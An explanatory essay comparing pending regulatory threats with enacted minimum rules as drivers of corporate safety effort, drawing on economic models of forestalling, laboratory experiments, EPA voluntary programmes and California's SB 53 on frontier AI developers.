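# Pending Regulatory Threats and Enacted Minimum Rules as Drivers of Corporate Safety Effort

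## Threatened rules, enacted rules and how safety effort is measured

Governments get companies to protect other people by passing binding rules, such as emission limits for factories or capital requirements for banks. They also get results when an official gives a speech or a legislator introduces a bill, because companies that want to avoid a law or be ready for one change what they do before any vote. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026), a paper mainly about internet platforms, lists studies that found such responses among electricity companies, cereal makers, banks, broadcasters and Swedish textile firms. AI safety advocates can pursue either a law or the prospect of one, and they disagree about which to rely on.

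Safety effort means what a firm spends or gives up to reduce harm to others, not what it promises or publishes. A regulatory threat is a credible prospect of a binding rule that no authority has yet adopted. An enacted minimum is a binding rule that sets the least a firm must do. A firm overcomplies when it does more than the rules in force require. Forestalling is voluntary action by firms meant to prevent or soften a law. The law professor Aram Gavoor, whom City Journal quotes, thinks companies govern themselves partly for this reason. Economists call forestalling "preemption", but American lawyers use that word for the displacement of state law by federal law.

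Those who favour keeping a threat open argue that a firm has reason to make extra effort when it cannot tell whether a rule will come or how strict it will be. The effort may persuade legislators to leave the industry alone, and if it does not, the firm is better prepared. Once a statute passes, the firm can look up the minimum it must do. Thomas Lyon, an economist writing in *Regulation* (2003), observed that industry self-regulation tends to emerge under a strong regulatory threat, whereas government-sponsored voluntary programmes tend to appear where no threat exists and achieve modest results. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, cites several scholars who likewise think voluntary approaches work best with a strong threat behind them. The legal scholar Tim Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, argued that the best time for officials to use threats instead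 of rules is when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, and that the practice is much harder to justify in a settled industry. By that test, AI is a good candidate. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards*, a theoretical paper, describes settings in which a government that wants cleaner technology does best to regulate with some probability rather than with certainty.

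Those who want binding rules answer that a threat lasts only as long as someone in office is willing and able to carry it out. That person may be gone after an election, and a firm that was doing extra for fear of a law can then stop without breaking one. A statute stays in force until a legislature musters the votes to repeal it. It also applies to firms that never worried about the threat or that left the work of keeping regulators away to their competitors. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, a post that welcomes AI companies' voluntary policies, rejects them as a substitute for regulation on the grounds that companies are unlikely to adopt them universally or with adequate oversight. Threats also make it harder to hold officials accountable because, as Álvarez Ugarte points out, officials often make them in private, so outsiders cannot see what they asked for or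 what they let go in return. Brito (2014), replying to Wu, questioned both how well threats work and how arbitrarily officials could use them.

### From talk to enforcement

A threat and a statute are two points on a longer scale, and comparing a weak threat with a strong statute, or the reverse, causes much confusion.

1. Talk. An official says that something ought to change, in a speech, a hearing, a letter or a private meeting. Álvarez Ugarte sorts such pressure by how public it is and how formal. He reasons that officials who have taken formal steps, such as holding hearings or publishing a white paper, are probably more committed to regulating, so firms have more cause to respond. His definition of a threat is generous: any act by which an official with power over a firm conveys a wish that it behave differently. That takes in some talk that no firm has reason to believe.
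2. A bill, or a proposed rule if an agency is writing it. Firms now have a text and can estimate what it would cost them. The text may still die. A bill that the US Congress has not enacted by the end of its two-year session lapses, according to UCF Libraries' *Bills and Resolutions in Congress*, a library guide. For agency rules, Chang, Kalmenovitz and Lopez-Lira (2024), in *Follow the Pipeline*, traced nearly 43,000 US federal proposals since 1995. Two in three became rules, after 21 months on average, and agencies withdrew the others after 41 months on average.
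3. A law passed but not yet in force. Firms know that the duty is coming and can prepare for it, though legislators may still amend or delay it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced AI models known as SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, apart from some provisions that wait until January 1, 2027, as National Law Review sets out.
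4. A law in force. The duty binds, but a firm may still judge that nobody will check.
5. A law enforced. Some authority inspects, sues or fines, and firms learn from the early cases what the wording means in practice.

Uncertainty generally falls along this scale, but effort need not change consistently with it. A bill with strong backing may worry a firm more than an old statute that no one enforces. The rules a firm expects can also be stricter than those eventually enacted. In September 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the concessions that legislators had made to SB 53's opponents, including dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million. A developer that took the earlier draft seriously would have been preparing for audits that the law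 did not impose.

The stages also overlap. A company can be subject to a California law while Congress considers a bill to displace it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report on frontier AI rules that covers the period to June 2026, describes a federal framework that preempts state laws as a stated goal of the US government. Passing a law also doesn't remove the threat of a stricter one. This makes it harder to learn from past cases. A researcher who compares the year before a rule with the year after it will miss whatever firms did while the rule was pending. Chang and colleagues conclude that this is a large part of firms' total response, since they make substantial adjustments years before a rule is final.

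### How one rule can be a floor and a ceiling

A rule is a floor if firms may not do less than it requires, and in practice a ceiling if it leads them to do no more. Suppose a town that has never regulated smoke alarms starts requiring landlords to fit one on every storey, and all its rented houses have two storeys and four bedrooms. The rule is a floor for a careless landlord who had no alarms and must now fit two in each house. A careful landlord had been fitting one in each bedroom, partly because the council had talked about rules after a fire and he hoped to prevent them. The next time he refurbishes a house, he looks up the requirement and fits two. The rule has become a ceiling for him, although it still allows him to fit four.

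The two houses had four alarms in total before the rule and have four after it. The town is probably still safer, because two alarms in a house that had none should do more good than the extra two did in the house that had four. But a town full of careful landlords would have become less safe under the rule. The required minimum doesn't always act as a ceiling, since a landlord whose insurer gives a discount for bedroom alarms would continue to install more than the rule requires.

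Some years later, an inspector would find exactly two alarms in most houses. This is bunching, the clustering of firms or products just on the compliant side of a legal threshold.

The council could have written the rule in other ways. A technology-forcing standard would require something existing practice cannot yet achieve, such as an alarm that burnt toast never sets off. A general duty, which is binding but open-ended, would require landlords to keep their houses reasonably safe from fire, and courts would decide what that meant. A management-based rule would require each landlord to write and follow a fire plan, with the contents left largely to him. The careful landlord could easily cut back to two alarms because the rule specified a number. A general duty would have set no such number, but it would also have left him less sure when he had done enough.

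The American laws on advanced AI that have passed so far largely ask companies to do what the leading ones were already doing. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Such laws may set a useful minimum for companies that lag behind, and Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) describes SB 53 as a new "regulatory floor". Tech Policy Press' *The storm clouds looming past the state moratorium* argues instead that weak regulation is as harmful as none if it legitimises what the industry already does. That argument is a prediction about a possible federal law that would override the states, not evidence that any company has cut back.

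### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Because legislators need something they can count, the California Legislature defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including those the developer uses for later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a worry that companies will stay just below one of these thresholds, which would be a different kind of bunching, just outside the law's reach.

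A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for and responds to catastrophic risks from its models. It typically names dangerous capabilities, such as expert-level help with building a biological weapon, describes how the company will look for them, and commits the company to safeguards if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version a responsible scaling policy. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* credits early policies of this kind with creating urgency around protective measures and making a pause more likely if a company cannot put those measures in place quickly enough. Companies began writing frameworks before any law required them. In its findings in SB 53, the California Legislature described publication as an industry best practice that the major developers had established voluntarily, but said that some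 developers' reporting fell short.

### What counts as effort

Researchers and journalists judge a company's safety effort by its promises, published policies, spending or outcomes. These measures can move in different directions, and the easiest to observe are the least reliable.

Firms can make promises without spending much at first, and they have most reason to do so while a threat is pending, because a promise may be enough to end it. Counting promises therefore tends to overstate what threats achieve. Some promises are real but cover things the firm would have done anyway. Lyon described this problem in schemes that give companies credit for early cuts in greenhouse gases, where participants have an incentive to inflate the forecast of what they would have emitted and then claim credit for "anyway" reductions. The same caution applies to every measure of effort, because what matters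 is the difference between what a firm did and what it would have done with neither a threat nor a rule.

Published policies are better evidence than press statements because outsiders can hold the company to a text, but they still record intentions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague alignment, mainly because the law yields disclosure of intent, while the principles call for demonstrated capability and verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) also objects that a developer can change its policy simply by publishing an update. The statute does allow this, provided that the company publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

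Counting published policies also tends to overstate the effect of statutes, because a law that requires publication raises the count whether or not anybody runs an additional test. However, outsiders can learn more about a company's conduct from a policy it must legally follow than from the same policy when it was voluntary. Wildeford writes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that even voluntary commitments can become industry best practice, which courts may then use in negligence cases and legislators may turn into binding rules. Published policies can therefore have later consequences even if they do not measure current effort.

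Spending is a more direct measure of safety effort, if it includes what a firm gives up, such as the revenue it loses by delaying a product. Accounts rarely show such losses, and the overhead they do show mixes safety work with much else. Chang and colleagues found that firms facing more proposed rules relevant to their business had higher overhead costs, lower capital investment and lower profits, regardless of the burden of rules already in force. This is good evidence that firms respond to proposed rules, but weak evidence about safety, because overhead includes lawyers and lobbyists as well as engineers, and the lower investment looks like managers waiting to see what happens.

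The public cares about outcomes, and for pollution a regulator can often measure them in tonnes. For rare disasters, outcomes are nearly useless as a measure of safety effort. The California Legislature is concerned with single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A few years without one would be weak evidence that developers were careful, since careless developers would probably have avoided one too. *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, a post on the tools people use to follow AI governance, notes that Stanford's AI Index tracks legislative activity, enforcement actions and compliance costs, while other trackers catalogue documents or score governments' readiness. None of them records whether the policies work. For frontier developers, the best available evidence comes mostly from intermediate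 steps: tests that a company actually ran, releases that it delayed, and access that it gave to outside evaluators.

### Effort now and effort over the years

Even with a good measure of safety effort, whether threats or statutes produce more of it could depend on the period studied. The case for threats is strongest for effort in the current year, and the case for statutes is strongest for total effort over a decade, so both could be correct.

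Suppose that firms put in 10 units of safety effort a year during a three-year threat of regulation, then 2 a year after it lapses. Under a statute they would have put in 6 every year. The threat produces more effort in each of the first three years, but the totals are equal after six years, at 36 units each, and after ten the statute is ahead by 60 to 44. These numbers are invented, but the real comparison also depends on how much higher effort is under a threat, how long the threat stays credible, and how far effort falls when it ends. The average federal proposal in Chang and colleagues' data spent 29 months in the pipeline, which is a rough guide to how long threats last. If a threat ends because the rule passes, the total should include the effort under both.

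Adding up safety effort over the years treats each year as equally important. This is roughly fair for a pollutant that accumulates, but it may be badly wrong for catastrophic risk from AI. If dangerous capabilities arrive in the second year, effort in that year is worth far more than steady compliance in the eighth, and a regulatory threat that lapses in the fourth has already had most of its benefit. If the most dangerous models are further off, durability matters more. Adding up effort across firms creates a similar problem. The total can rise because the most careful developers are doing more while the least careful one does nothing, and a single careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster.

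## Why a firm acts before a law is passed

It makes sense for a firm to prepare early for a law it expects, since a factory that will have to replace its filters in three years may as well buy the better ones now. It is harder to explain why a firm would try to stop a law by volunteering part of what it would require, because the firm accepts a definite cost to avoid one that may never come. Business people nonetheless recommend doing so. *Preempting future regulations* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) quotes the technical director of an American appliance makers' association, who believed that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government".

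### How modest action can stop a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-regulation and Social Welfare*, explained the strategy by looking at the people who want the law. Campaigning is expensive for them. They have to find one another, learn the subject and pay for lobbying, and they will do so only if they expect a law to improve matters by more than the campaign costs. An industry that has already made part of the improvement leaves them less to gain. In *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (2004), Lyon and Maxwell set out a simple version of this as a game with three stages:

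1. An industry chooses how much pollution to cut voluntarily. It cannot reverse the investment afterwards.
2. An environmental group sees the result and decides whether to pay the fixed cost of a campaign.
3. If the group campaigns, a regulator proposes a law, which passes with some probability. If the group stays out, there is no law.

Suppose a law would require 10 units of abatement (cuts in pollution), and campaigning for it costs the group as much as it values 3 units. If the campaign were sure to succeed, the industry could prevent it by volunteering 7 units, because the other 3 would only cover the campaign's cost. If the campaign had a 50% chance of success, 4 units would be enough, because a 50% chance of 6 more is worth 3. In general, the industry must volunteer the law's requirement minus the ratio of the campaign's cost to its chance of success.

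Both the industry and the group campaigning for a law can gain when the industry acts first. If the industry did nothing, a campaign with even odds of winning a 10-unit requirement would bring the group an expected 5 units at a cost of 3, a net gain of 2. If the industry voluntarily provides 4 units, the group gets all 4 without campaigning. If x units cost the industry x squared, it pays 16 instead of facing an even chance of paying 100. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identified conditions under which forestalling a law leaves everyone better off, because nobody has to spend money on politics.

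### What the threat of a law buys

In that game the industry either satisfies the group or doesn't. Legislators are often easier to persuade gradually, so suppose instead that each unit the firm volunteers lowers the probability of a law, p, by 0.1 from a starting level p0. The law would again require 10 units, and x units again cost the firm x². Voluntary units count towards the requirement if the law passes, so the firm's expected cost is 100p + (1 − p)x².

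With p0 = 0.6, a firm that does nothing expects to pay 60. If it volunteers x units, its expected cost is 60 − 10x + 0.4x² + 0.1x³, which is lowest at about x = 4.6, where it is 32. The chance of a law falls to about 14%. Expected abatement is 0.14 × 10 + 0.86 × 4.6, or about 5.4 units, against 6 if the firm had done nothing. The same sum for a weaker and a stronger threat gives:

| Chance of a law if the firm does nothing | Units the firm volunteers | Remaining chance of a law | Expected abatement | Expected abatement if the firm does nothing |
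|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 4.6 | 14% | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 100% | 5.8 | 42% | 7.6 | 10.0 |

A stronger threat leads to more voluntary effort, but the public also loses more expected abatement. Each voluntary unit lowers the expected legal requirement by one unit (a tenth of 10), but adds a unit of abatement only if the law fails, because the law would have required that unit anyway. Expected abatement therefore falls by the number of voluntary units times the remaining chance of a law. This drop is zero in the top row and 2.4 units in the bottom one.

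This result depends on how easily legislators are satisfied. If each voluntary unit lowered the chance of a law by 5 percentage points rather than 10, the firm facing a 60% threat would volunteer 3.7 units, the chance of a law would fall only to 42%, and expected abatement would be 6.3 units, more than if the firm had done nothing. So a threat of a law can produce more expected abatement when legislators are hard to satisfy than when they are easily satisfied.

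This calculation leaves out timing. A firm that acts while a bill is pending cuts pollution years before the law would have bound it. Suppose the firm facing a 60% threat volunteers its 4.6 units at once, and the law, if it passes, applies from the fourth year. Over ten years, expected abatement is about 51 units, against 42 had the firm waited. The calculation omits the money that voluntary action saves both sides on campaigning and the government on enforcement. It also counts a certain 5 units as equal to an even chance of 10. Without voluntary action there is a 40% chance of no abatement, which matters if the first few units prevent the worst harm.

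It also makes voluntary action look better than it is by assuming that the firm keeps up its effort after the threat has gone. That is reasonable for a chimney filter, which the firm has already paid for, but much less so for a team of safety testers, whom the firm has to pay every year.

### Making a deal with the regulator

The firm in the table acts alone and hopes that legislators notice. A regulator could instead offer to drop the law in return for an agreed cut. Segerson and Miceli (1998) analysed such deals in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*. In a working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), they showed that with a single firm there is always a deal that both sides prefer to leaving the outcome to the legislature. They also found that the agreed cut is generally larger when the law is more likely to pass.

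In the example above, a firm facing a 60% chance of a 10-unit law expects to pay 60, so it would accept a deal to cut up to about 7.7 units. A regulator who cares only about the expected cut would refuse anything below 6. Both sides can gain from a deal because each further unit costs more than the last, so a certain cut of 6 units costs the firm less than a 60% chance of having to cut 10. At a 20% chance of a law, the range of acceptable deals is 2 to about 4.5 units. Where the two sides settle within the range depends on their bargaining power.

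Any of these deals brings more abatement than the 4.6 units the firm would undertake alone, except that when the threat is weak, the worst deal only matches the 2 units it would have volunteered. The firm agrees to do more in exchange for certainty. But a regulator can offer that certainty only if the legislature will go along, and an American agency, for instance, cannot promise that Congress won't pass a bill.

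### When a likelier law brings less effort

Lyon and Maxwell found that a stronger threat of regulation does not always lead an industry to do more voluntarily, even in their simple game, although policymakers usually assume that a stronger threat is better. If the law still requires 10 units but a campaign costs the group only 1 unit, the result depends on the law's chance of passing. Below 10%, the group never campaigns and the industry does nothing. Between 10% and about 17%, the industry volunteers up to about 4 units, because satisfying the group costs less than fighting the law. Between about 17% and 75%, it does nothing and hopes that the law fails. At 50%, for example, it would need to volunteer 8 units to satisfy the group, at a cost of 64, while fighting the law costs it 50 on average. Above about 75%, it volunteers nearly 9 units, because otherwise it would very likely have to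 do 10.

In the table, effort rose steadily with the threat because each unit of voluntary effort gave the firm some protection. In Lyon and Maxwell's game, voluntary effort gives no protection unless it is enough to satisfy the group. The table probably fits better when a legislature has many undecided members, and the game when one determined group is driving the bill. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that as an issue matures and a law becomes more likely, there may be a burst of voluntary action, a quiet period, then another burst.

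They also asked what happens when the industry doesn't know how much a campaign would cost the group. Here greater uncertainty means a wider spread of possible costs around the same average. In their simulations a proposed law has a 90% chance of passing. Rescaled to a 10-unit law, their results are:

- If a campaign costs 3.4 units on average but could cost 1 more or 1 less, growing uncertainty raises voluntary effort from just over 6 units to just over 7. The industry starts to worry about a group that can campaign cheaply, and it can afford to satisfy even that one.
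- If a campaign costs 1 unit on average and could cost nothing or 2, growing uncertainty lowers effort from about 9 units to just under 8. A group that can campaign for free will always do so, and the industry gives up on it and satisfies only the groups for which a campaign is expensive.

Uncertainty thus does not guarantee extra effort, which weakens the simplest argument for keeping a threat open. Lyon and Maxwell think uncertainty might still explain voluntary action where no law seems near, such as the promise by 28 companies to cut greenhouse gases through the Chicago Climate Exchange while the Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. They infer that a group should be unpredictable if firms expect it to stay out of politics, but should make its intentions clear if firms expect it to act. Their argument is theoretical, and they offer no data on which case is more common.

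### Leaving it to competitors

A firm that spends money to stop a law also protects its competitors, so each firm would rather the others paid. The discussion so far has left out this free-riding by treating the industry as one firm. Segerson and Miceli concluded that it can make a voluntary agreement less likely.

The worked example shows how quickly voluntary effort can fall as the number of firms grows. Suppose that identical firms each face the 10-unit requirement, and that the law's 60% chance of passing now falls as the industry's average effort rises. A single firm volunteers 4.6 units, as before. With two firms, each volunteers about 3.1. With ten, each volunteers only about 1, because a firm that pays for an extra unit raises the industry's average by a tenth of a unit. The law then still has about a 50% chance of passing. Expected abatement with ten firms is 5.5 units each, slightly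 more than the 5.4 for one firm, because most of it comes from the law, which is more likely to pass.

Firms need not contribute equally to preventing regulation. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, modelled two identical firms that compete for an investor's money while a regulator considers forcing them to disclose more. The firms usually disclose just enough to keep the regulator away. In many cases this requires one firm to disclose more, letting the second benefit while contributing less. The two firms may also fail to settle which goes first. Suijs and Wielhouwer conclude that a regulator does not always need a whole industry to sign up, and that a few market leaders may be enough.

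Negotiation can give the laggards more power. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Manzini (2000) studied a regulator who bargains with several firms and found that the firm with the most aggressive attitude towards environmental control essentially determines the outcome. The two results differ partly because the regulator in Suijs and Wielhouwer's model considers only whether investors would gain enough from a rule to justify its cost, so one firm can make up for another. That is plausible for information or a shared pollutant, but less so for the risk of a disaster, where lawmakers may judge an industry by its most careless member and the efforts of the others may not prevent a law.

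### Showing what a firm can do

Voluntary effort also gives the government information. If a firm halves its pollution, officials learn that it can afford to do so and may then ask for more. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* illustrates it with prisoners of war, who may be given a heavier workload if they work hard at first and reveal how much they can do. The problem arises when officials know less than the firm about its costs and cannot commit in advance to leaving the target alone. Lyon and Maxwell returned to this argument in 2016.

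In the worked example, suppose each voluntary unit pleases some legislators but convinces others that the law would be cheap, so the chance of a law falls by 0.05 per unit instead of 0.1. As calculated above, the firm cuts its voluntary effort from 4.6 units to 3.7. If the two effects cancelled out, volunteering would not reduce the chance of a law, and the firm would stop.

A firm's fear that its voluntary practice will become a requirement is realistic, since legislators do copy such practice, as California's did in SB 53. But a firm that is ahead may not mind. Lyon and Maxwell note that firms sometimes act voluntarily to shape a coming rule or to raise their rivals' costs, and a leader whose practice becomes law pays little extra while its competitors have to catch up. A firm should worry most when officials can raise its target without raising everyone else's.

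### Regulating at random

If a government promises not to require a cleaner technology until firms have developed it, firms have a reason never to do so. If it sets a date instead, it will be tempted to postpone when the industry isn't ready in time. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* uses a model of one government and one domestic firm to show how an unpredictable threat of stricter standards can solve this problem.

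Each period, the government decides whether to impose a strict standard. If it does, the game ends, and a firm that is not ready has to license foreign technology. If it waits, the firm decides whether to pay for another round of development, which may fail. The firm needs two successes to meet the standard. If development is cheap, the firm does it without being threatened. If development is too expensive, the government regulates at once. In the middle range, the government does best to regulate with some probability each period, so the firm can escape the risk of being caught unprepared only by finishing the technology.

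Even a small threat of regulation can lead a firm to invest. Suppose a year of development costs the firm 9 and has an even chance of success, success is worth 10, and a law that catches the firm unprepared costs it 50. Without the threat of a law, the firm won't invest, since it would pay 9 for an even chance of 10. If it values next year's money at 90% of this year's, a 2.5% yearly chance of surprise regulation is enough to make it invest.

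After the first success, the government lowers the probability of regulation or drops the threat altogether, which rewards the firm for its progress. A government that cares too openly about its own industry gets less development, because the firm knows the government would rather wait. The argument is weakest here as advice to legislators. It requires a government that would impose the standard on an unready industry, and a government that has just postponed a deadline has given firms reason to doubt that it would.

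### Threats in the laboratory

Economists have tested some of these mechanisms with volunteers who play firms for money. The experiments concern runoff from farms, where a regulator can measure pollution in a river but not each farm's share of it. Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed letting farmers meet a target voluntarily, with a tax on all of them if they fail. But doing nothing can also be stable, because a farmer who expects the others not to cut pollution would waste his effort by cutting his own.

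Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2006) tested the scheme in *An Experimental Exploration of Voluntary Mechanisms to Reduce Nonpoint Source Water Pollution*, with 138 participants at Cornell University in groups of six. Each participant chose how much to emit, and 20 units was the most profitable level. The group target was 72 units, an average of 12 per member. After five rounds with no policy, some groups faced a tax in all of the next 18 rounds, while others faced only the threat of one. If a threatened group's total exceeded 72, every member paid a tax for three rounds on each unit above a threshold, before the group got another chance to comply voluntarily. A lower threshold meant a heavier tax. Suter and colleagues tried a mild threat (a threshold of 66), a severe one (50), and one where the threshold dropped by a unit for every unit by which the group had exceeded the target. In a final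 version, groups under the severe threat could talk for up to five minutes before every fifth round, but their agreements were not binding.

| Policy | Rounds out of 18 in which groups met the target voluntarily | Emissions per person, first nine rounds | Emissions per person, last nine rounds | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax from the start (threshold 72) | does not apply | 13.5 | 13.6 | 82% |
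| Mild threat | 1.5 | 14.8 | 17.3 | 80% |
| Severe threat | 5.75 | 12.9 | 14.2 | 75% |
| Threat that grows with the shortfall | 3.5 | 12.9 | 13.8 | 82% |
| Severe threat, with talking | 17 | no estimate | no estimate | 98% |

The emissions figures for the threatened groups cover only untaxed rounds. Efficiency is the share of the possible gain to society that a group achieved over all 18 rounds, assuming each unit of pollution does the same damage. Because it includes the taxed rounds, it reflects the effects of both the threat and the tax itself.

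The threats had a strong effect at first. In the opening round under a threat, 58 of the 72 participants who could not talk emitted 12 units or less. But if each of six people has an 80% chance of doing their share, all six do so only about a quarter of the time. Eight of the 12 groups never met the target voluntarily, and participants learned that others were not doing their share. Under the mild threat, average cuts then fell from 5.2 units in the first nine rounds to 2.7 in the last nine, while cuts under the tax stayed at about 6.5. The severe and growing threats remained much more effective, and emissions under them did not differ significantly from those under the tax.

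Talking nearly eliminated the problem. Three of the four groups that could talk met the target in every round, and the fourth would have done so if a member had not typed the wrong number. However, the 98% and 82% figures are not a fair comparison of a threat with a tax, because the taxed groups were not allowed to talk, and Suter and colleagues report that talking had greatly improved results under a tax in earlier experiments. *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010), the published article that followed, concluded that the severity of the threatened tax and the chance to communicate are critical.

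Each policy was tested on only four groups, so one cooperative group can change an average substantially. The threats were more credible than real ones, because the tax followed automatically whenever a group missed its target and no election could cancel it. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether firms can coordinate under a threat than about whether they will believe it. Even the coordination may be hard to reproduce outside the laboratory, because competitors who meet to agree on how much each will spend risk breaking antitrust law unless the government convenes or exempts them.

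## What polluting firms did when rules were threatened

Unlike laboratory experimenters, who set the threat themselves, field researchers have no record of how likely a factory owner thinks a new rule is. They instead use measures that should rise and fall with that likelihood, such as the number of environmental campaigners in a state or the share of a factory's emissions that a proposed rule would cover. These measures are the weak point of most field studies. Data on pollution are better. American factories above a modest size must report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, although they often estimate the figures themselves.

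### A voluntary programme with no rule behind it

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, from 1988 levels. It was the agency's first formal attempt to get companies to voluntarily do more than the law required. Companies that joined filed plans that nobody could enforce. Of the 10,167 companies the EPA invited, 1,294 joined, but they accounted for 59% of the releases in 1990.

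Between 1990 and 1996, releases of the 17 chemicals covered by the EPA's 33/50 programme fell by 59% at companies that had joined and by 43% at companies that had not. The programme may have caused little of that gap, since companies that meant to cut anyway had good reason to join. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, estimated that the programme reduced participants' releases by less than 19%. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?*, argued that the effect disappears once the analysis accounts for changes over time that affected every firm. Releases were falling across industry, so a company that joined in 1991 would probably have emitted less by 1995 anyway.

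Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied the same question using data on 319 manufacturers from 1989 to 1995. They also allowed for changes over time, but found that joining the voluntary program cut releases by more than 45% of participants' 1990 level, with most of the cut coming in 1992. This estimate deserves some caution because it is much larger than the gap in the raw data, where participants' releases fell by 50% on average between 1991 and 1995 and other firms' fell by 34%. The larger effect depends on statistical adjustments for differences between the two groups, including some the researchers could not observe.

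These cuts do not by themselves show that firms were responding to a regulatory threat, because no bill or proposed rule backed the programme. Innes and Sam measured the threat by the number of Sierra Club members per head in the states where a firm had its plants. They followed the forestalling model of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, who had tested it on state totals and found that toxic releases fell faster where more people belonged to conservation groups.

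Looking at individual firms, Innes and Sam found that 1% more members went with a rate of joining that was 1.4% to 2.4% higher, and with releases about 0.3% lower. They read this as evidence of forestalling, but there are reasons to doubt it:

- The link with releases passes only the loosest of the usual tests for chance (the 10% level).
- Before any adjustments, participants operated in states with slightly fewer Sierra Club members per head than non-participants did.
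- Sierra Club members can worry a firm without any new law. Plants in states with more members tended to face more enforcement actions under the existing rules, so a firm that cut its releases there may have been trying to avoid a fine.

*How Effective Is Green Regulatory Threat?* (Antweiler 2003) found a weak effect. This result is hard to interpret because the estimate would be small if firms ignored the threat, but also if the measure used for the threat tracked it badly.

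The 33/50 evidence is clearer about enforcement. The EPA had said that participants would get no relief from normal enforcement, but Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 joining had reduced a plant's inspections by between 26% and 37%, and its chance of an enforcement action by 44%. Firms that had been through an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join. It looks as though firms volunteered partly to avoid scrutiny, and officials gave them less of it in return. If so, the programme depended on laws already in force, since a firm has no reason to seek leniency from an agency that cannot punish it.

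### A rule that never reached the metal finishers

Metal finishers, which plate and coat parts for other manufacturers, faced a proposed rule. In 1995 the EPA proposed new limits on wastewater from factories that make metal products and machinery. In 2001 it proposed a stricter version that covered more sectors. It issued the final rule in 2003 but exempted metal finishers. At the end of 1997, while the rule was still pending, the EPA and several trade associations launched a voluntary scheme, the Strategic Goals Program. Members agreed to meet targets by 2002, such as halving the metals they released to air and water, and received free audits and technical help.

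*Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) compared the effects of the threat and the scheme at 199 plants, 65 of which were scheme members. The rule concerned water, but the study looked at air emissions because the same processes cause both kinds of pollution and almost nine in ten plants reported no releases to surface water.

Between 1995 and 2003, average emissions fell by 7% at members of the voluntary scheme and by 56% at non-members, though a few very large polluters dominate those averages. After adjusting for differences between plants, Brouhle and colleagues found that membership had no significant effect over the whole period. Members seem to have cut emissions less than other plants up to 1999–2000 and more afterwards. The stricter proposal of 2001 may have made members more eager to show officials that the scheme was working. But the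 scheme's targets were also due in 2002, and that deadline would produce the same pattern.

The threat appears to have worked much better, but Brouhle and colleagues' measure of it has a serious problem. They used the change in the share of a plant's emissions that came from chemicals the rule would cover. Plants whose share fell also cut their total emissions by more, among both members and non-members, before and after 2000. They concluded that plants were reducing their exposure to the coming rule.

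If a plant emits 100 pounds, of which 60 are covered chemicals, and halves the covered ones, its total falls to 70 and the covered share falls from 60% to 43%. Both figures fall whatever led the plant to make the cut, because they are calculated from the same data. The correlation suggests that plants with large reductions tended to make them in the covered chemicals, as one would expect if they feared the rule. But a cheaper substitute for one common solvent, or the loss of a customer whose parts needed it, would have the same result.

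A cleaner test would be whether plants that started with a high share of covered chemicals, and so faced a greater threat, later cut more. Brouhle and colleagues used the starting share only to explain which plants joined the scheme. It helped explain joining in a smaller sample of 166 plants but not in the full sample.

The EPA exempted metal finishers from the rule because its analysis showed that half of the shops that do finishing to order would have closed. The exemption is therefore poor evidence that voluntary cuts can stop a rule.

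### Power plants waiting for a lawsuit

The best-designed of these studies concerns coal-fired power plants, whose owners feared lawsuits under an existing law rather than a new law. In the 1970s Congress set strict sulphur limits for new plants and exempted existing ones unless their owners substantially modified them. Owners were supposed to tell regulators about major changes under a procedure called New Source Review, but the EPA barely enforced this for two decades. In July 1998 it signalled stricter enforcement, and by October the trade press reported that it planned to pursue utilities. The first lawsuits came in November 1999, and by the end of 2000 the government had taken action over 46 plants. A company that lost might have to install equipment costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, or close the plant.

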